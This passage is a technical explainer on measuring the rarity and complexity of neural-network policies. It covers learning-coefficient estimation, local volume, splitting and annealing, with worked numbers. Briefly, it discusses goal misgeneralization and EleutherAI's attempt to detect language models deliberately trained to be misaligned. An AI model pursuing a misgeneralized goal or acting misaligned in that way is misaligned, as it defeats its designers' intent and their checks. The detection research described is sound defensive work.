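This is close to the correct value of 1/2 only if βa is much larger than γ. With β = 1,000 and γ = 200, weights with curvatures of 2, 0.2 and 0.02 contribute 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively. The estimate therefore counts the directions in which regret rises steeply enough to outweigh the pull, so estimates made with pulls of different strengths aren't comparable.

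Weakening the pull is also risky. A soft pull rules out no weights, so when β is large enough, the target distribution puts more probability on better policies anywhere in the space than on w* and its neighbours. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate approaches the true λ under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

In their experience, the step size matters most. If it is too small, or the walk too short, the regret is still climbing when the program averages it, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the weights overflow. Lau and colleagues calculate how often the Metropolis rule would have accepted the steps, and recommend a step size that gives an acceptance rate of 90% to 95%. They use this rate only as a diagnostic and do not reject any steps, so the errors remain in the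 sample. Estimating the gradient from small batches of data adds further error, and as Furman and Lau point out, the method loses its formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices without applying any nonlinear function in between. These networks can only compute linear functions, but many combinations of matrices produce the same function. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated random networks with up to about 100 million weights, and their estimates closely followed the formula at all sizes. The team had to retune the estimator's settings for each size, and some runs diverged. They used a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps for networks with about 1,000 weights, and a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps for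 the largest.

Furman and Lau also tested the estimator on a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Its estimates were nearly identical to those of a slower sampler, which uses all the data at every step and applies the Metropolis correction, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared several samplers on deep linear networks and found that the ones adapting the step size to each weight estimated λ better.

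The true local learning coefficient is unknown for large nonlinear networks, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates from similar networks, such as checkpoints of one training run, using identical sampler settings.

### Estimates away from a minimum

The definition requires w* to be a local minimum of regret, but researchers often want to follow λ during training, when the weights are still moving. Cai works out what the estimator returns on a plain slope with no curvature. If the gradient of the regret is g, the walk settles downhill of its starting point, and β times the mean excess regret is

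−β²|g|²/γ.

With β = 1,000 and γ = 200, a gradient of length 0.1 gives an estimate of −50. In a region with both slope and curvature, the estimate combines this negative term with the ordinary positive one. The variance-based version gives +50 on the same slope. It never produces a negative value, which would be impossible for λ, so it gives less warning that the starting point was not a minimum. Cai concludes that estimates at such checkpoints describe the landscape at the chosen scale and are not estimates of λ.

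The variance also includes noise from evaluating each network, much as luck in test episodes distorts the scores of policies. Cai evaluates every visited network on several independent batches and subtracts the variance between them. In a test on small networks that classify handwritten digits, this noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at the 40th pass through the data. Between passes 40 and 100, the estimates fell in all five training runs without the correction but rose with it.

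### Extending the theory to reinforcement learning

Singular learning theory was originally about predicting data, where a model assigns a probability to every observation. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend it to policies. They first need a rule for how experience should change the probability of each set of weights. Their generalized posterior after n episodes is

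p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) × exp(−n × Gₙ(w)),

where φ is the density of the reference distribution and Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret of w from those episodes. It is a tilted distribution whose inverse temperature is the number of episodes. The exponential form is a modelling choice that treats the probability of an outcome as falling exponentially with its cost.

Other policies may have produced the episodes, so Gₙ weights each episode by how many times more likely the policy under consideration is to take the same actions than the policy that played it. Suppose an episode had two decisions, and the policy that played it chose each action with probability 0.5. For a policy that would choose each with probability 0.9, the episode's weight is 0.81/0.25 = 3.24. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel in this ratio, so the program can compute the weight without them.

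The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight in the posterior before normalization, so regions with low free energy hold most of the probability. For a small region around a local minimum w₀, Elliott and colleagues prove that

free energy ≈ n × Gₙ(w₀) + λ ln n,

with an error that grows more slowly than ln n. The first term is the cost of poor performance. The second comes from the volume calculation above, with n in place of β. They also prove that β times the mean excess regret tends to λ in this setting, which justifies the estimator.

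For a region around an optimal policy, the theorem's main condition is that no possible episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment responds deterministically and the network can represent an optimal policy, even if the starting state is random. It fails if the best action pays 1 or 0 on a coin toss, because the best expected return is 0.5 and half of the episodes exceed it. The theorem therefore excludes many tasks in which luck affects the outcome. Lau found an error in the original condition, which the November revision of the paper corrects.

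A local minimum that is not optimal must also satisfy a condition called relatively finite variance. Roughly, the noise in comparing a nearby policy with w₀ has to shrink along with their true difference in regret. Elliott and colleagues say this must be verified case by case. The proof also requires the policy's action probabilities to be analytic functions of the weights.

### When a complex policy overtakes a simple one

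The formula implies that a worse policy can have more posterior probability than a better one if its λ is lower. Suppose policy A has a regret of 0.2 and a λ of 30, and policy B has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 130. The regions around them have equal free energy at the number of episodes n* for which

n*/ln n* = (difference in λ)/(difference in regret) = 100/0.1 = 1,000,

so n* is about 9,100. After 1,000 episodes, the region around A is more probable by a factor of about e⁵⁹¹. After 20,000, the region around B is more probable by a factor of about e¹⁰¹⁰. The shift is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. The calculation ignores the constant c, which can move the crossing point. If the constants favour A by another 100 nats, n* rises to about 10,200.

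Elliott and colleagues relate this to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but is not the one its designers intended. With limited data, the posterior can put more probability on a policy that pursues a simpler, wrong goal than on the intended policy, even though the intended policy has lower regret.

If two policies have equal regret, the posterior concentrates near the one with the lower λ as n grows. Cullen and colleagues use this case to explain grokking. They treat memorizing and generalizing solutions as two regions with nearly zero training loss, where the generalizing region has the lower λ.

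All this describes a posterior rather than gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues leave the relation between the two as an open problem. They still use the formula to predict that training will have long plateaus separated by sudden drops in regret, and that λ will rise at each drop.

### The mouse and the cheese

To test this, they trained agents to control a mouse in an 11 × 11 grid with cheese in one square. The return was 1 for reaching the cheese in one move and shrank by 2% for each additional move. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained by a basic policy-gradient method. The task has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

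Training typically passed through three phases. In the first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In the second, it reliably headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. In the third, it went straight to the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues estimated λ at six checkpoints per phase in 25 independent runs, using the task settings that most often produced both transitions.

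| Phase | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Towards the corner | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

As predicted, the estimate rose sharply at each transition while regret fell. The overall size of the weights instead grew steadily through training. Elliott and colleagues also tested whether λ was merely a linear function of regret and rejected this hypothesis (p = 0.0001), though the relation could still be nonlinear.

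In the later part of the third phase, the estimate gradually declined in every run, although the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this to mean that training found simpler ways to represent the same behaviour. The free energy formula favours this drift, because at equal regret only λ matters. Another cause may be the softmax that the network uses to compute its action probabilities. A softmax never gives exactly 0 or 1, so further training can keep pushing the probabilities closer to those values. That would make the regret less sensitive to small changes in the weights and lower the estimate.

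They also repeated the estimates with the cheese always in the corner, where the policies of the second and third phases both have zero regret. The estimates were much noisier, but the transition between these phases was still often visible as a spike or a change of slope. So changes in a network can show up in λ even when its score on the same episodes stays the same.

The absolute values of the estimates are less reliable than their ordering. The sampler used β = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies' average return was 0.33 lower than the trained policy's. The maximum return is 1, so these policies are severely damaged and far from the limit of small excess regret that defines λ. The average loss was only 0.03 for the first phase. The estimates show that later policies are much more fragile under the same disturbance, but they may differ considerably from the true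 coefficients.

Raising β would keep the sampler closer to the trained policy, but the differences in regret would be smaller and harder to measure through the noise of random episodes. Elliott and colleagues describe several ways the settings can go wrong. With a weak pull, a high β and a small step size, the sampler may keep training the policy and find better ones. With a weak pull, a low β and a large step size, it wanders among ordinary bad policies. This is a bigger problem for regret than for the usual loss in supervised learning, because regret has a maximum and goes flat once a policy fails completely. With a strong pull and a low β, the differences in regret are tiny compared with the noise. For each checkpoint, they ran five chains of 6,000 steps, which took about five GPU-hours.

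The experiment also doesn't fully satisfy the theorem's conditions. The network uses ReLU units, which are not analytic because they have a kink at zero, and its softmax prevents it from representing a perfectly deterministic optimal policy. The first two phases may not be true local minima, since training eventually left them. The agreement with the predictions therefore supports the general picture, but the theorem does not guarantee that agreement in this setting.

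### A slope, not a value

Even an exact λ would not give a policy's log-rarity. In the example of 100 yes/no decisions, no policy has a regret between 0 and 1, so the volume stops shrinking below a regret of 1 and λ is zero. A perfect policy still has a log-rarity of 100 bits, all from the constant c. λ is usually also zero for a network that faces a limited number of situations and always takes its highest-rated action, however rare its policy is, because small enough changes to the weights alter no action.

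With continuous weights, both parts can be large. Replace the decisions with 100 dials, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the regret be the sum of the squared distances from the middle settings. The dials are well determined, so λ is 50. For ε up to 1/4, the exact log-rarity is

131.6 + 50 × log₂(1/ε) bits.

At ε = 0.01 this is 464 bits, of which the constant accounts for 132. The formula is inaccurate for larger ε, because the ball of good settings reaches the edges of the allowed range. For example, a typical random setting has a regret of about 8.3. The true log-rarity at that regret is about 1 bit, but the formula gives −21 bits.

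The local learning coefficient λ also leaves out other clusters of strong policies. Suppose one cluster has a volume of 2⁻¹⁰ × ε²⁰ and another has 2⁻¹¹⁰ × ε¹⁰. The second has the lower λ, and it has the larger volume once ε is below about 0.001. But at ε = 0.1 the first has a log-rarity of 76 bits and the second 143, so nearly all the strong policies belong to the cluster with the higher λ. Ten hidden neurons can also be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and these exact copies lower the log-rarity by 21.8 bits without changing λ.

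Computing a log-rarity from the slope λ also requires the volume around the policy at one particular ε. If that volume corresponds to 464 bits at an excess regret of 0.01 and λ is 50, reducing the excess regret to 0.0025 raises the log-rarity to 564 bits. This figure is an upper bound on the log-rarity over all policies, because it covers only one neighbourhood.

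## Measuring the volume around one known policy

When training has already found a strong policy, one can measure the volume around it by moving the weights in random directions and recording how far they can go in each direction before the behaviour changes. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for networks with up to 31 million weights. The method needs no levels, and the computation it takes does not depend on how rare the policy is. However, it can miss nearly all of the volume.

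### Radii in random directions

The method refines a 2020 proposal by W. Ronny Huang and colleagues. With the trained network as the anchor, it works like this:

1. Pick a random direction in the space of weights.
2. Find the distance r at which the behaviour stops matching the anchor's to within a tolerance. Bisection does this by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary.
3. Repeat for many directions and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights.

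The volume of the region is this average times the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. In two dimensions, the directions cut the region into thin slices like a pizza, and a slice twice as long has four times the area. In n dimensions, it has 2ⁿ times the volume.

Scherlis and Belrose measure the change in behaviour by the average KL divergence between the anchor's output probabilities and the changed network's on a sample of inputs. A tolerance of 0.01 nats means the changed network gives about 1% less probability, on average, to outputs drawn from the anchor's predictions. This measure can be computed without knowing the correct answers and is always zero at the anchor.

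The region may have no boundary in some directions. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, several pixels were always blank, so the weights attached to them had no effect and the region's ordinary volume was infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the network's weights. The volume is then the region's probability under that distribution, which is finite.

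The same procedure works with regret instead of KL divergence. With 20 halvings per direction, 1,000 directions require 20,000 evaluations, which would take less than seven minutes at the speed Oller and colleagues reported for CartPole. But randomness in the test episodes would make the boundary harder to locate, and a small error in r becomes a large one in rⁿ.

### Why the average falls short

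An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 from its centre along 500 axes and 10 along the other 500 has 10⁵⁰⁰ times the volume of the unit ball. A random direction has about half of its squared length in the short axes, so it leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of about 1.41. Raising that distance to the power 1,000 gives an estimate of 10¹⁴⁸ for the volume ratio, which is too small by 352 orders of magnitude.

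Taking more samples hardly helps. The largest of 1,000 values is about 10¹⁸², often hundreds of times the second largest, so the average is roughly that value divided by 1,000, or 10¹⁷⁹. A million directions would give an average of about 10¹⁹⁴. Most of the true average comes from directions that point almost entirely along the long axes and leave the ellipsoid at a distance of about 7.1, and these turn up only about once in 10³⁵² draws.

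The volume estimate is unbiased, but almost every run gives a value that is far too low. The shortfall grows with the number of weights. With a million weights and the same two lengths, a typical direction would give an estimate about 352,000 orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose found that the plain average underestimates the volume around real networks by millions of orders of magnitude.

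To fix this, they favour directions in which the region is likely to be long. They multiply each random direction by a matrix that stretches some axes and shrinks others without changing volume, then correct the average for the uneven sampling. In the example, stretching the long axes by √10 and shrinking the short ones by the same factor makes every sample give exactly 10⁵⁰⁰.

For a real network, the curvature of the KL divergence indicates which axes are long. If the divergence grows as the square of the distance, the radius along an axis is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature along that axis. Computing all the curvatures of a large network is impractical, but the Adam optimizer already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which serves as a rough substitute.

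Ways of rescaling are easy to compare because an unbiased estimate of a positive quantity is rarely much too high. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^(−m). The largest estimate is therefore almost certainly the most accurate. On a network with 4,810 weights, rescaling each weight by its own curvature gave much larger volume estimates than no rescaling, and using Adam's averages worked about as well. Surprisingly, the full matrix of curvatures, which also captures how weights interact, hardly helped. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the flattest directions at the anchor are slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region.

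### Pythia and ConvNeXt

The largest test used Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, and 20 passages of text. With a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the estimated probability of drawing a network from the neighbourhood of the trained model was about 10^(−3.6×10⁸). This corresponds to roughly 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Because the method tends to underestimate volume, the true number of bits is probably lower.

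Some of these bits come from the precision that each weight needs, and others from its distance from the centre of the reference distribution. A weight that training has moved x standard deviations from zero adds about 0.72x² bits for its position alone, or 18 bits at five standard deviations. The number of bits for the same network would therefore change if the initial distribution were wider.

The volume around Pythia fell rapidly at the start of training and then more smoothly. Rescaling gave larger volumes throughout, but the estimates with and without it followed parallel trends, so the trend is more trustworthy than the absolute volume.

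Scherlis and Belrose also trained two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on small colour photographs. They "poisoned" one version by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images while it learned the ordinary training images. The poisoned network ended with a smaller volume than the normal one, even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, which both networks classified well. But it had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000, when its performance on new images also began to diverge from the normal network's. Without rescaling, a single direction around the normal network determined the average, because its value was so large that it almost reached the bulk of the rescaled samples.

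Networks with smaller volumes can generalize better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko used the older method, without the rescaling by curvature, to measure the region where training loss stays below a threshold. Poisoned networks again had smaller volumes, but so did networks trained on more correctly labelled data. The researchers trained some networks on all 60,000 MNIST images and others on only 60, then measured the volumes of both on a set of 60 images. The networks trained on more data had much smaller volumes, yet networks of this kind classified 97.7% of new images correctly, compared with 67.5% for those trained on 60.

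Fan and colleagues also found that the largest radius around a trained MNIST network shrank as a power of the number of training images, with an exponent of about −0.18. Each tenfold increase in data therefore added about 0.6 bits per weight. During grokking on modular arithmetic, volume shrank steadily while accuracy on new problems rose. In Cullen and colleagues' explanation of grokking, however, the generalizing region has the lower λ. The two results are compatible because a region can have less volume at one tolerance and still lose volume more slowly as the tolerance tightens.

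EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose worked, later tested whether local volume could identify language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Local volume did this poorly, although random changes to the models' internal activations separated them well. Average local volume also did worse than chance at flagging anomalous inputs. EleutherAI separately studied small networks learning modular addition and found that volume generally fell with training but did not predict which networks would grok.

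### A slope that depends only on the number of weights

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance ε for Pythia, the estimated volume shrank roughly in proportion to ε^(n/2). Halving the tolerance therefore added n/2 bits, or about 15.5 million, to the negative log of the volume. An exponent of n/2 is the largest value λ can take at a smooth minimum, and published estimates of λ are lower.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest two explanations: KL divergence may have fewer flat directions than training loss, or the Gaussian reference distribution may obscure the flat directions by cutting them off smoothly. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Lau and colleagues' proof that replacing one smooth, positive reference distribution with another leaves λ unchanged. A flat direction adds nothing to the slope even when the Gaussian cuts it off, so the slope should still be below n/2.

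The estimator may also produce this slope. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 weights affect behaviour, and the cost is the sum of their squared changes. The true λ is 50. A random direction has about a tenth of its squared length in those 100 weights, so it reaches the boundary at a distance of about √(10ε). Halving ε divides this distance by √2, and divides the estimated volume, which scales as the thousandth power of the distance, by 2⁵⁰⁰. The estimated slope is therefore 500, because hardly any sampled direction lies almost entirely within the 900 free weights. Rescaling by a fixed matrix does not change this, as every radius still shrinks in proportion to √ε.

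If this is what happened with Pythia, the shortfall grows as the tolerance tightens, by 450 bits per halving in the example. A slope of n/2 also gives no information about how many of the weights are redundant, whereas estimates of λ by Langevin sampling do seem to give some. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that these estimates closely track how well Pythia models can be compressed, for example by storing their weights with less precision.

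### From one neighbourhood to log-rarity

Local volume includes only networks that behave like the anchor, so it is closer to a description length than to a log-rarity. For example, if Pythia is the anchor, a language model that predicts text equally well but makes different mistakes falls outside the neighbourhood, however common such models are.

The method also counts only networks that can be reached from the anchor along a straight line on which every network behaves acceptably. These networks form a star domain. Suppose a policy has two weights and works well whenever their distance from zero is between 0.99 and 1.01, so that the good settings form a thin ring. From an anchor in the middle of the band, straight lines that stay inside the ring reach only about 9% of its area, which adds 3.5 bits to the estimated rarity. With 1,000 such pairs of weights, each of which has to stay in its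 own ring, the method would add about 3,500 bits. It also misses the identical copies of a network produced by reordering its hidden neurons. For 1,000 hidden neurons, this adds about 8,500 bits, which is still tiny compared with 1.2 billion.

Each omission makes the policy look rarer than it is. So if every network in the neighbourhood reaches the score threshold, the neighbourhood's estimated bits are almost certainly an upper bound on log-rarity. Defining the neighbourhood by similar behaviour does not quite guarantee that every network reaches the threshold, since a network within 0.01 nats of the anchor may score slightly worse. Defining it by score avoids this problem and also includes policies that behave differently but do as well, provided the straight line from the anchor to them stays inside the boundary.

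### A slower check by thermodynamic integration

Scherlis and Belrose propose checking their estimates with thermodynamic integration, using samples from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Their random walk can change direction, so it can explore parts of the region that straight lines miss.

Physicists already measure volumes in a similar way. Casiulis and Martiniani (2022), in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, describe random walks that stay inside a region while a spring pulls them towards a reference point w*. With a spring of stiffness k, let v(k) be the volume of the region when each point w counts with weight exp(−½k|w − w*|²). A very stiff spring keeps the walk so close to w* that it never meets the boundary, and a standard formula gives v(k). The full volume is v(0). Differentiating ln v(k) and integrating back gives

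ln v(0) = ln v(K) + ½ ∫₀^K (mean squared distance from w* at stiffness k) dk,

where K is the stiffest spring. One therefore runs walks with many different springs and averages the squared distance in each. For a network, the weights would also include the density of the reference distribution.

Casiulis and Martiniani tested the approach on cubes, whose volume in high dimensions lies mostly in long, thin corners. They first drew 100 million random points in the smallest ball around the cube, but by 30 dimensions essentially none landed inside the cube. Walks with different springs, which exchanged positions so that none stayed stuck in a corner, measured the volume to within 10% in up to 500 dimensions. In 500 dimensions, the cube fills about 10⁻¹⁵⁶ of the ball, a log-rarity of 518 bits. Casiulis and Martiniani used MBAR instead of direct integration to combine the results of the walks.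 Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016) had found excellent agreement between the two calculations in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*.

Scaling this up to a language model would take a lot of compute. For cubes, the number of springs grows in proportion to the dimension, or to its square root if they are spaced well. With 31 million dimensions, even the square root is more than 5,000, and each walk would have to run long enough to mix. It is also uncertain how well the samplers would work. *From Global to Local* notes that theory does not yet explain why Langevin-type methods recover as much local information as they do.

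Nobody appears to have published a finished check of this kind on the Pythia or ConvNeXt estimates. According to project documentation indexed by Ecosyste.ms, the existing software can dramatically underestimate volume, and a replacement based on thermodynamic integration, named palamedes, is in progress. After the disappointing detection results, EleutherAI wrote that it was not planning further research on local volume.

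The closest completed work starts from the reference distribution instead of a trained network. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, ran Langevin sampling at a series of inverse temperatures and added up the area A under the curve of mean training error. If a network drawn from the final tilted distribution fits all N training examples, its expected error on new data is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

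2(A + ln(2√N/δ))/N.

With 2,000 examples, an area A of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 11%. By the Chernoff bound, A is also a lower limit on the log-rarity of a perfect fit, whereas local volume gives an upper limit. The calculation assumes exact samples at every temperature, which existing theory cannot guarantee for real networks. Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrated their practical estimates with a second run on random labels, where the true error rate is known.

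## What an estimate guarantees and how to test it

Losing a cluster or raising β too quickly makes strong policies look rarer than they are. Errors in this direction can be enormous, but an unbiased estimate rarely errs far in the other direction. Let p be the probability that a random policy is strong, and let p̂ be an estimate that is never negative and equals p on average over many runs. If more than one run in 20 gave a p̂ of at least 20p, those runs alone would push the average above p. So p̂ is below 20p with at least 95% probability, and taking logarithms gives

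log-rarity < −log₂ p̂ + log₂ 20 = estimated log-rarity + 4.3 bits.

This bound follows from Markov's inequality. The margin is 6.6 bits for 99% confidence and 10 bits for 99.9%. The bound holds for any number of particles, even if the run missed a cluster. For the robot that slides or walks, most runs with 500 particles find no walkers and end near 37.6 bits, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is 41.9 bits, well above the true value of 31.0.

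Several runs allow a smaller margin. The chance that all n independent estimates are at least a times too large is at most 1/aⁿ. With 95% confidence, the log-rarity is therefore below the highest of the n estimated log-rarities plus 4.3/n bits. For five runs, this margin is 0.9 bits.

### When the guarantee applies

Splitting gives an unbiased estimate if the initial policies are exact draws from the reference distribution, the user fixes the levels in advance, the moves preserve the distribution above each level (even if they mix poorly), and the scores contain no noise.

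The proof follows the one for annealed importance sampling, with the product of the survival rates in place of the weight. Discarding the particles below a level and recording the survival rate is equivalent to setting f to zero for those particles, and copying random survivors doesn't change the expected value. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) cites a 2011 proof by Amrein and Künsch for randomly moving particles, but notes that existing implementations for continuous-time processes are generally biased.

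The argument fails if the levels are chosen during the run, because they then depend on the particles. Bréhier and colleagues' proof for adaptive levels assumes exact draws above each level, and they warn that Metropolis moves introduce a bias that vanishes only as the number of moves grows. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* drops that assumption for random paths. A program can restart a path from the point where it crosses a level, but a policy has no such point. For moves like those used on policies, Cérou and Guyader prove that the adaptive estimate converges to p as the number of particles grows, which is a weaker guarantee than unbiasedness.

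The simple solution is to run splitting twice. A pilot run chooses the levels, and a second run with fresh particles keeps them fixed. The guarantee then applies to the second run.

Annealed importance sampling also has this guarantee if the user chooses the temperatures in advance. Its weights estimate Z(β), but multiplying each final weight by exp(−β × score) if the final policy is strong, and by zero otherwise, gives an unbiased estimate of p. No such guarantee has been proven for nested sampling. In *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) found that nested sampling overestimated the normalizing constant too often for a guarantee of this kind to hold.

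Noisy scores are especially dangerous because they make strong policies look more common than they are. In the earlier example of lucky weak policies, the run estimates a log-rarity of 20 bits and the bound would be 24.3 bits, but the true value is 40 bits.

### Why rarity is harder to prove

No similar bound exists for underestimates. An unbiased estimate can be far too small in nearly every run if a few rare runs give estimates large enough to raise the average to the true value. In 2015 experiments by Grosse and colleagues, one unbiased estimator was more than 1,000 nats (over 1,400 bits) too low on a matrix factorization model.

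Grosse and colleagues explain that a lower bound on a normalizing constant only requires finding regions with a lot of probability, while an upper bound requires showing that none have been missed. Similarly, a few strong policies with known weights are enough to establish a lower bound on how common strong policies are, but an upper bound requires ruling out clusters that nobody has found.

A claim that a policy has at least 300 bits of log-rarity therefore needs other evidence. This can be a proof, as for the binary perceptron, or an exact value of Z(β) combined with the Chernoff bound. Failed random draws also give a valid lower bound, but it is low.

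### Running the annealing backwards

Bidirectional Monte Carlo, the method that Grosse and colleagues introduced in 2015, bounds the other side by starting from an exact sample of the target. For policies, the target is the tilted distribution at some β. The run lowers β to zero in small steps and at each step multiplies its weight w by exp(−(decrease in β) × score). By the same argument as for the forward run, the average of w is 1/Z(β). Markov's inequality then limits how far −ln w can fall below ln Z(β), and combining this with the Chernoff bound gives, with 95% confidence,

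log-rarity(s) > (βs + ln w)/ln 2 − 4.3 bits.

For the 100 yes/no decisions, an exact sample at β = ln 9 is easy to draw because each decision is right with probability 0.9. A backward run with 1,000 steps and perfect transitions gives about 53.0 bits, and subtracting the margin of about 4.3 bits gives a lower bound of about 48.7 bits on the log-rarity. If a forward splitting run gives 55.9 bits, adding the same margin gives an upper bound of 60.2 bits. The two bounds hold jointly with at least 90% confidence.

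Splitting can't be reversed in this way. A policy above a threshold keeps the same weight when the threshold falls, so the backward weight would always be 1.

The backward run must start from a policy drawn at random with the right probabilities, and a trained network isn't such a draw, however good it is. Suppose annealing has the same trouble with the robot as splitting does. A forward run typically ends among the sliders and gives 37.6 bits. An exact sample is almost certainly a walker, and a backward run from it measures only how much the walkers' own volume changes, which gives 20 bits. The 17.6-bit gap makes the problem visible. If the backward run instead starts from a slider that training happened to find, it also gives 37.6 bits. The gap disappears, but the supposed lower bound of 33.3 bits is false.

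Statisticians can get an exact sample of a model's parameters given the data by drawing the parameters at random and then generating the data from them. The same method works for policies if the task is planted, meaning that someone builds it around a random policy. For the 100 decisions, one could draw a policy with fair coins and then write an answer key that agrees with each of its decisions with probability 0.9. Given that key, the policy is an exact draw from the tilted distribution at ln 9. The method doesn't work for real tasks, because their answers are already fixed. The other source of exact samples is a problem small enough to enumerate, but there one could simply count the strong policies.

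Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, use simulated data as a stand-in for real data. They fit the model's general settings to the real data, simulate a similar dataset, run the method in both directions on it, and check that forward runs behave alike on the two datasets. They describe this comparison as heuristic, and it could miss a cluster that exists only in the real task.

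They also prove that the average gap between the backward and forward estimates of ln Z is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the forward run's final samples and the target. On grids of 49 states, they could calculate both quantities exactly. With four peaks separated by a barrier, the summed divergence was 1.09 nats and the gap was 1.18. On an easy grid, the divergence was 0.005 and the gap was 0.07, more than ten times larger but still small enough to show correctly that the samples were close to the target.

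### What each check can detect

Without an exact sample, the user can only use checks that can expose an error but can't rule one out. Repeated independent runs show how much the result depends on chance. It is better to compare their estimates in bits, because on the probability scale one large estimate hides the differences among the rest.

Estimates from too few runs can look consistent and still be wrong. In the test with two channels, *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* used six million runs with horizontal position as the score. At one temperature the average estimate was 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it fell to 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ without the 1,000 largest values. A few hundred runs would probably have included none of those 1,000 and given an estimate that overstated the rarity by almost 3 bits, with a confidence interval that was much too narrow. The paper recommends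 trying several progress measures and adding runs until their confidence intervals overlap, though six million runs weren't enough at a lower temperature.

Doubling the number of particles can show that a run was too small to hold a cluster, though one doubling may not be enough. For the robot, 78% of runs miss the walkers with 500 particles, 61% with 1,000 and 37% with 2,000. The median result therefore stays near 37.6 bits after the first doubling and falls towards 31 after the second. When Yallup and Handley ran a conventional nested sampler on their cluster of 55 atoms, ln Z averaged 230.7 with 2,048 particles and 243.0 with 4,096, with standard deviations between runs of 11.6 and 5.8. The average moved by 12.3 nats, or almost 18 bits, so the smaller runs had not converged.

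Another check is to trace the final particles back to the initial draws. Some loss of ancestors is normal. If splitting keeps the best tenth of 1,000 particles through 16 levels, and ancestry has no effect on survival, only about a dozen of the original policies have descendants at the end. A much smaller number suggests that the particles still resemble their ancestors and that the result depends on a few lucky initial draws. In one run with two channels, all 20 final particles came from two ancestors. A normal count is only mildly reassuring, because this check can't detect clusters that the initial draws missed.

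Forward and backward annealing can be compared without an exact sample by starting the backward run from a trained policy. If the two runs disagree, there is a barrier or a jump in the typical score, as in the maze with squared rewards, but agreement proves little, as in the sliders example.

Small problems with exact answers are best for finding programming errors. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* simulates a drifting particle with a version of the algorithm that deliberately mishandles ties. In an easy setting, where 600 million direct simulations confirmed the correct probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, the faulty version gave 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, an error of one bit. In a harder setting, the same fault gave 1.4 × 10⁻¹² instead of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, an error of 6.4 bits, so a one-bit discrepancy on a small test is worth investigating. Passing such a test doesn't show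 that the moves will mix on a larger problem.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence if they are likely to fail in different ways. Splitting and annealing both start from random policies and move toward stronger ones, so they can miss the same cluster of strong policies. Grosse and colleagues (2015) mention that even very different algorithms have produced nearly the same value with high confidence when all of them were far from the truth.

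Yallup and Handley's comparison of nested sampling with thermodynamic integration shows that such a check can test the stated error and the sampler's settings as well as the estimate. For the rise in ln Z between β = 0.6 and β = 1, a single nested sampling run gave a value 1.3 nats lower than thermodynamic integration, a difference of more than twice the combined standard error. But the results of five nested sampling runs had a standard deviation of 0.73, so the stated error of 0.4 for a single run was too small. Using 0.73 instead, the difference is about 1.5 combined standard errors, which is unremarkable. Before they lowered the sampler's target acceptance rate from 50% to 30%, the discrepancy was 3.4 standard errors.

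The thermodynamic integration used only three temperatures, and the energy's variance peaks between them, so discretization may explain part of the difference. The comparison also leaves out the rise in ln Z from β = 0 to β = 0.6, which an estimate of log-rarity must include. That rise accounts for about 87 of the 235 nats in the paper's estimate of ln Z at β = 1.

### Reporting five runs

Suppose five independent splitting runs, each with 1,000 particles and levels from a separate pilot run, give these invented results:

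| Run | Log-rarity in bits | Share of the average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 51.6 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 52.4 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 47.0 | 88.7% |
| 5 | 51.9 | 3.0% |

The five logarithms average 51.0 bits. Averaging the corresponding probabilities and then taking the logarithm gives 49.1 bits.

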